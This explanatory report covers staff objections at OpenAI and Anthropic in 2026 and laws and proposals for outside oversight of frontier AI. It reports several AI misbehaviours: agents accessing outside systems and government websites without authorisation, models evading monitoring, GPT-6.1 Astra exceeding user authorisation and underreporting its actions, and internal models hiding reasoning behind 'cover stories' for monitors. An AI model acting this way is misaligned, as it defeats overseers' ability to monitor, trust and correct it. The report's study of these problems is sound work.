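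OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons and didn't mention objections from staff. On the same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The staff's letter and the departures may have made leadership more willing to pause. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own models, which gave it plenty of reason to pause anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the staff influenced the decision.

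Four days before the announcement, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two companies reached different decisions within a week, although models from both had recently gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

OpenAI's pause lasted only weeks. The company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. The pause gave engineers time to isolate the test systems and extend the monitoring, but anyone who had wanted OpenAI to stop building more powerful models got only a delay.

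### One researcher leaves and another stays

A researcher at Anthropic and another at OpenAI resigned in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that one cited ethical concerns and the other left partly to write poetry. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, and his announcement had more than 115 million views within two days.

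Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He objected to the race to build AI that can improve itself. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also objected to a private company making the decision. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wanted companies to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a worldwide race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

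Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the whistleblower hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He did not accuse the company of breaking its rules, so a channel for reporting violations would have been no use to him. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

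Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees are more concerned the more senior they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

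Both men stayed. Hubinger's posts suggest how he could do so without contradicting his views. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from its present models was low, but he feared a later system that AI itself would help to build. Someone with those beliefs can support today's releases and still expect to do more good inside the company when the dangerous decision comes. Staying does more good only if that person recognises the decision in time and has some influence over it.

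In WYSO's interview *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compared the companies' reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each company sees a rival carrying the ring and concludes that it should carry the ring instead. But Coxon was less sure about leaving than his announcement suggested. At Stanford University in November, he said he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he had kept his OpenAI shares, which he agreed were "blood money".

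This episode is unusually well documented, because outsiders can read almost everything Coxon and Hubinger said. Its effects are much harder to establish. Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace that month, and politicians took an interest, but the summer's incidents had already alarmed all of them. No particular training run or release is known to have stopped because Coxon left.

### A model that OpenAI held back

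On 28 September, less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company was responding to concerns raised by its own researchers.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent than earlier ones when it met an obstacle, but worse than it should have been at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence is hard to separate from exceeding authorisation, because a model that never gives up may try to get around a restriction as well as a bug.

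This is the clearest public case of an objection stopping a release at an AI company. The researchers objected beforehand, the company agreed, and an official gave a technical reason. OpenAI didn't name the researchers or say how many objected. It also didn't say whether anyone in leadership had wanted to release the model, so leadership may have already agreed with the researchers.

The company had other reasons to be careful. A week earlier it had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It had also revealed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. Executives from several AI companies, including OpenAI, were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions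 would have been both dangerous and embarrassing.

The researchers stopped one version of Astra, but this disrupted OpenAI less than it might have, because the company carried on with the rest of its plans. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. By early December it had also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Three dismissals

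Within days of that decision, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They and the company largely disagree about why.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR when METR helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account, in which a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

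Balesni, who was also working on monitoring, said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email inbox, which the company had once asked her to use for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and told the executive straight away.

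On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. They asked the company to bring in outside assessors as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and let its researchers speak openly with independent experts. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to do what had been a normal part of the job. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's less monitorable models.

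OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express prints in full. The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

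The public can't tell which of these accounts is right. OpenAI says it keeps personnel matters private, which is normal but prevents outsiders from checking the alleged breach. The three can describe what their managers told them, but not what the investigation found. They may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

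In April 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers on its superalignment team, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Two rounds of such dismissals don't prove that the stated reasons were a pretext, though they look suspicious. People whose job is to examine dangers with outsiders have more to object to than most of their colleagues, and more chances to break confidentiality rules. The three researchers said OpenAI was making up its policies as the investigation went along. If so, something an employee did within the rules in July could have looked like a breach by September.

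Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that didn't happen. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR among four groups that would examine the company from inside. According to thezvi, some of OpenAI's former safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. The three had kept part of what they asked for, but they had lost the jobs that might have let them see whether it worked.

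### Staff divided in November

By late November, employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about future models as well as the next release. Mills reports that some wanted to stop training new models, while others wanted the companies to keep their future frontier models for internal use only. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Korbak had said he was warning OpenAI about losing this kind of oversight before it dismissed him.

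Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. More than two dozen people spoke to the reporter, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the dispute. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who contact a journalist are not a random sample. An anonymous survey like the one Boudreau and colleagues ran in Bangladesh would give a much better idea of how many employees agree.

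OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic challenged the compromise that some of its critics favoured. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began during training. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to the delay in pretraining.

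Researchers also warned Axios that testing and using these systems inside the companies carries its own risks, according to Business Today. If they are right, cancelling a launch but continuing to use the model internally leaves much of the objection unanswered. It also makes the model harder for outsiders to examine.

Neither company has announced that it will stop training. In early December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees that revenue would be the company's most important business metric as it prepared to go public. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that he also promised to build safety and security into everything the company did, and urged staff to resist commercial pressures that interfered with its mission. An employee who objects would still have to argue that a particular pressure does so.

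### What differed between the cases

| Objection | Who objected | Effect on the decision | What became of the objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's leadership, 2023 | Four of six directors | Dismissal reversed within days | Three left the board |
| Exit terms, 2024 | Departing employees | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Free to speak |
| Release of o1, 2024 | Many unnamed employees | None known | Not known |
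| Monitoring during tests, 2026 | Two unnamed employees and others | None until after the summer's incidents | Not known |
| The pace of AI development, summer 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of several companies | OpenAI paused some training, for reasons it didn't attribute to staff | Many stayed |
| The race to superintelligence, September 2026 | Coxon, with partial support from Hubinger and Marks | None known | Coxon resigned; the others stayed |
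| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unnamed OpenAI researchers | OpenAI held the model back | Not known |
| Loss of monitoring, 2026 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | OpenAI said it agreed with them | Dismissed, for disputed reasons |

In the same year, OpenAI employees raised two sets of concerns about models going beyond what people had authorised. The company rejected the early warnings about monitoring but accepted the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

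One difference was that those who warned about monitoring could point only to something OpenAI wasn't doing, whereas those who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra could describe how the model behaved. The early warning might have been more valuable, because it could have revealed problems before they reached anyone outside the company, but it was easier to dismiss. Boisjoly had the same trouble when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his fear about cold O-rings.

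The later objection also came when OpenAI expected objections. A release has a date, a standard to meet and a head of safety systems whose job is to say whether the model meets it. The amount of monitoring in a test, by contrast, is the sort of routine choice that worries Rosenbacke and colleagues. The early objection seems to have been easier for OpenAI to ignore because nobody had to answer it before work could continue, even though an early objection should be easier to act on.

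Seniority helped objectors less than one might expect. Leike ran a team but couldn't get the computing power the company had promised him. The directors in 2023 had more formal authority than any other objectors, but they failed because the staff and the main investor refused to cooperate. Jain's position was stronger in practice than theirs, although the chief executive or someone he chose still made the final decision on releases. The head of safety systems was speaking for a decision the company was willing to carry out.

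The objections also varied greatly in how much they required a company to give up. OpenAI could drop its exit terms and lose almost nothing, and it could replace GPT-6.1 Astra with a cheaper model the next day. Coxon was asking companies to abandon a race that their leaders believed they had to win. The public record contains no case in which staff objections alone made a leading AI company give up that much.

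Outside pressure was another factor, and it changed sharply over the summer. When employees warned about monitoring, the company had a release date to meet and they had no public incident to point to. By September the company had to make apologetic statements, lawmakers were asking questions, and a meeting with the president was ahead. But outside pressure doesn't always favour caution. In 2023 it came largely from an investor who wanted the chief executive back.

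All of these advantages were present in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The better evidence came partly from tests that OpenAI had improved after the summer's incidents, which also created the outside pressure. If OpenAI held back a profitable model on its researchers' advice during a quiet month, with no substitute ready, that would be much stronger evidence that the company had changed.

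### What the public doesn't hear about

A successful objection may never be reported. If an engineer persuades her manager to run another test, and the test leads to a repair, neither has any reason to tell a reporter. Companies sometimes publicise their caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but usually when the decision is too large to hide or makes them look good.

If failed objections get more publicity than successful ones, objecting will seem less effective than it is. Suppose employees raise 100 serious objections and half of them change a decision. If the public hears about 2 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, it will learn of one success and ten failures, and objections will seem to work only 9 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a success rate calculated from the table would be unreliable.

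The opposite error is also possible, because some objections are never made or never reported. Before May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to describe objections the company had ignored. Employees who fear dismissal may not object at all, and their silence looks like agreement. If the three researchers are right about the mood at OpenAI since October, there will be fewer objections to report, even if the models are no safer.

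A company may also keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to staff objections. When Axios asked about the unreleased Model 2, Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. Counting every unreleased model as a case where caution prevailed would therefore overstate how often it did.

After the November report, some politicians wanted to question the employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Most of the employees who spoke to Axios had not given their names, and they would have to decide whether telling Congress was worth the risk to their jobs.

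## Laws and proposals that give outsiders a say

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, gives some legal protection to employees who warn public officials about a dangerous model. But those officials can do little to stop the model. The state laws passed so far require companies to publish their plans and report accidents, and leave the activation decision to company leaders.

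### What companies must do before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

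The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

It is now illegal for a company to break its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally.

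The Act therefore holds companies to whatever rules they set for themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can reject the safety advisers' recommendation without breaking either the company's framework or the Act. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Because the Hugging Face hack physically hurt nobody, OpenAI would have to report it only if it fell under a narrow clause about models that deceive their developer. The clause covers deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

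New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers similar duties but only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. No large developer may build, release or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a company can file one without showing that its model is safe. A later New York State Senate bill would require regulators to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

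In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code promise to keep developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks to society acceptable. They also give officials a detailed report on each of their riskiest models when they put it on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that officials rely mainly on the company's general framework for a model in internal use, and that this framework is much less detailed. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

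The European Commission comes closest to being able to stop an activation. Since August 2026 it has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. This power applies to the European market, so it would be hard to use against a training run in California. Neither state law gives officials a comparable power to block a model because it is dangerous.

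### Whom the law protects

California protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Other employees can use the state's general whistleblower law to report violations, but a reckless decision may not break any law.

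A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that similar wording in federal law is hard to satisfy when experts disagree about how likely a disaster is and when it might happen. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Coxon's complaint about the race to superintelligence might meet her test but would probably be too general for California's.

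This part of the Act also protects only what an employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, not what they tell outside evaluators or journalists. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, it would not protect those conversations, though it might protect the warnings he gave inside the company.

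For reports that qualify, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule may be too slow, since OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing its August pause.

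Kwon and Casper note that New York's Act contains no whistleblower protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

### Who could block what under the bills in Congress

Three major American proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would give officials the power that the state laws lack. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, none of which Congress had passed by early December 2026.

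The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Work would continue until an official could show that disaster was close, so the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to stop, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a revised outline that contains no binding federal safety standards.

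Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has so far relied largely on voluntary commitments, including an accord that AI companies' leaders signed in September (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A licence that applied only at release would still let a company use the model internally while it waited for approval.

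The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier in a system's development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. Most of these measures would start after 18 months.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and fine it $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definitions cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face hack, which helped prompt the bill, began in a test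 of an unreleased model.

| Law or proposal | Who could block | What they could block |
|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Nobody | Officials can only seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody on safety grounds | A developer needs only a current disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | Work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
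| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models, and growth in abilities beyond a set pace |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Continued running of a released system after a serious incident |

A regulator can use such powers well only if it understands the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring tests before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had enough staff and tools to keep up. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might also test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. Whether it ran the tests itself or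 left them to private assessors, it would still need to hear from insiders, who may be the only people who know about a fault that the tests miss.

Companies often object that a rival will move ahead while they wait for approval. A law that applies to every American developer largely removes this concern about domestic rivals, but not about Chinese companies. Trump made a broader complaint in September, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

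### What the public wants

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

Respondents can say that the government should do more without considering any trade-off. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

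*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in that month's elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two issues, so the results don't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction.

These polls support giving the government a larger role, but none of them included a question about whom people would trust to stop a release, or whether a company should go ahead when its own engineers object.

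### A board that must approve each step

Hastings-Woodhouse describes in more detail how an outside decision could work. She imagines that the United States government has brought the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, into a single project under its control. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval at four checkpoints:

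1. Before pretraining, once the plans for the run are final.
2. After pretraining, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves.
3. Before internal deployment, where the board could allow some uses and forbid others.
4. Before giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted it. A simple majority could settle minor, reversible matters, such as a change to reporting rules.

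This would fix a weakness in the companies' current arrangements, because dissenters would know when the next decision was due and who would make it. The engineer worried about pretraining wouldn't have to wait for a meeting about release.

She would model the board's appointments on two nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. One of them has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. If such a board needed four votes to approve a step, no party could approve it alone.

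Four supermajority votes would delay many good systems. If the five judges in the earlier voting example saw fresh evidence at each checkpoint and four had to approve each time, a good system would pass all four checkpoints at the first attempt about 45 per cent of the time. The project could try again, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the delays might be long. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A single national project would at least have no domestic competitors. To address foreign competitors, she recommends that a government laboratory develop ways to check whether other countries are keeping to a treaty.

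It would also be hard to find qualified members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a distinguished record in machine learning isn't enough to qualify someone. She would choose people who understand those risks. But in the same survey, familiarity with the ideas strongly predicted greater concern about AI's dangers. A board chosen this way might start out more worried than other experts, just as a company's staff may start out more hopeful.

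### Who watches the board

A board that can stop the most powerful AI project in the world would itself be powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety, so it could halt a model but not decide how the government used one. She admits the line isn't sharp, because fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk the board's members tolerate.

Another problem with her design is that the board would both set the acceptable level of risk and judge whether a model met it. Technical experts are well placed to judge the model, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. A legislature could set the limit and leave the board to apply it.

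*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that communities at risk from military uses of AI share a binding veto with technical experts. The veto would apply only to dangers defined in advance and could be appealed. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed putting a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist on AI companies' boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These members would bring different interests to the decision, but the rest of the board could still outvote them.

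Presidents could also pressure the board. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model. Hanson said Trump gave no cause. A board member who feared the same treatment might find it hard to vote against a project the president wanted.

### Letting any member of staff stop the run

A board that meets at four checkpoints can't respond to a danger that appears between them. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run at once.

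The staff member would call a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the pause. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, the contact would avoid all interaction with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever started the pause might have to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear about it within several more hours. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt.

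At many Toyota plants, pulling the andon cord first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem isn't fixed by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers can therefore pull the cord often without much lost production. American offshore drilling rules require companies to let workers stop a task that puts people in immediate danger.

Ordinary employment law is much weaker. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the rule doesn't let a worker halt everyone else's work. The precedent fits AI researchers even less well because they usually fear for other people's safety.

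A spy, or an employee who opposes the whole project, could raise false alarms, but requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage. If 1,000 employees each raised one false alarm every five years, and each alarm cost an hour, the project would lose about 2 per cent of its training time. A saboteur who repeatedly raised false alarms would soon attract attention.

Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a version in which staff could only request a pause, and the risk team would have to review the request quickly. That would be harder to abuse, but it would work only if dangers developed slowly enough for the review. Losing an hour matters little in a run that lasts for months, so the immediate pause looks like the better choice. The greater danger is that staff would hesitate to use it, as the first officers did in the flight simulator.

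### A dissent channel that ends in a decision

Some objections need weeks of study. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions", which works roughly as follows:

1. An employee who disagrees with a technical position first discusses it informally with a manager. If that fails, the employee submits the objection in writing.
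2. The agency appoints a panel of three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can suggest one of them.
3. The panel examines the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who decides.
4. An employee who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal to a more senior official.

An employee who fears retaliation can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. The written objection goes first to a panel, whereas a formal dissent at NASA goes first to the next manager up. In the AI project, members of the internal audit team could sit on the panel.

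The process can be slow, and work doesn't automatically stop in the meantime. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The Commission let the plant keep operating while it considered the case. It rejected his view in 2014, and his appeal failed that September.

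An AI project could finish training a model in that time, so the dissent channel would work best together with the power to pause. If the engineer who suspects a fault could stop the run for an hour, and the board could extend the pause until a panel had taken a first look, her objection would be heard while it could still affect the outcome.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have offered outsiders a more modest role. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Within days, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law requiring such monitors. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

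Evaluators with this access could see problems long before release. A team of evaluators inside OpenAI in May might have asked about the agents' unauthorised traffic. Evaluators could also hear directly from dissenters, who would no longer need to persuade their managers to pass on a warning.

Amodei compares the plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that his evaluators would lack three things that make bank supervisors effective:

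- **Independent pay.** A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, because the money comes from the state or from a levy on all banks.
- **An escalation ladder.** A supervisor begins with a question, then gives a warning and then an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next.
- **Power to act.** A supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital.

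The researchers conclude that an evaluator without these powers is an auditor, whose report may arrive after the training run has finished. They may underrate publicity, since a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to fear a critical report. But Apollo Research will publish only two reports on OpenAI, which could make several irreversible decisions between them.

Evaluators can also be captured by the companies they evaluate. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its misleading accounts, and that American regulators let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. They suggest asking who can dismiss the evaluator and who pays the evaluator's pension. By those criteria, the government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be more independent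 than contractors the company hires, although some of these officials might hope for a job at the company later.

### A named owner and a supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a record that a company could keep on its own. Before anyone acted on an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would add the outcome later. One named person would be responsible for each decision. If that person overrode a serious warning, the company would name them in the public summary but keep the challenger's name confidential.

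The record would also cover routine choices made long before a release. At OpenAI, for example, the tests could not have continued until a named executive had put on record a decision to accept or override the two employees' warning about monitoring.

Naming one person as the owner of a decision can make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who protect their success rates by refusing very sick patients. They propose judging owners on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, regardless of how the decision turned out. That should also help dissenters whose reasonable warnings don't come true. But if managers have hundreds of decisions to record, they may start signing without much thought.

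The next step would be to appoint a supervisor who could stop a company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. The supervisor's team would work inside the company but not report to its chief executive. An independent body would pay the team from a fund financed by all the participating companies. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage.

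The supervisor could order only a short emergency stop, which the independent body could extend, and the company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to intervene, because regulators can fail by not using their powers.

Outsiders also need enough time to check each model, so companies would publish how long they took to build it and how long an independent review took. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and one team reviews them in turn, taking six months for each. The team would finish reviewing the first model six months after the company completed it, but the fifth model 14 months after. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt", and want companies to state in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

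A company could give the supervisor these powers by contract, so supervision could start without a new law. American banks did something similar before the country had a central bank, when New York's clearing house inspected its members and could expel those that failed. But a company facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract. The researchers hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers would refuse to deal with a company that left, but they accept that lasting supervision will need a law. The supervisor's power to stop training or releases would take effect only once enough companies had joined, to protect those that sign early.

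Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted their plan. They say that examples from other industries don't prove their plan would work for AI. They argue more convincingly for the supervisor than for relying on a contract, since the companies that most need supervision are the least likely to sign one.

### Limits agreed between companies

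On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

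Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. A company can calculate perplexity during pretraining, so a limit could apply long before anyone uses the model.

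Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because a company could stop at the agreed perplexity and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

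A better measure, perhaps one that combined several tests, would let dissenters point out that a model had passed an agreed limit. If rival companies had signed the same agreement and outsiders could check their compliance, leadership couldn't reply that a rival would ignore the limit. The companies might need legal protection, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. They would also all profit from setting the limits high and accepting weak evidence of safety, so someone outside the industry would have to approve the limits and the evidence.
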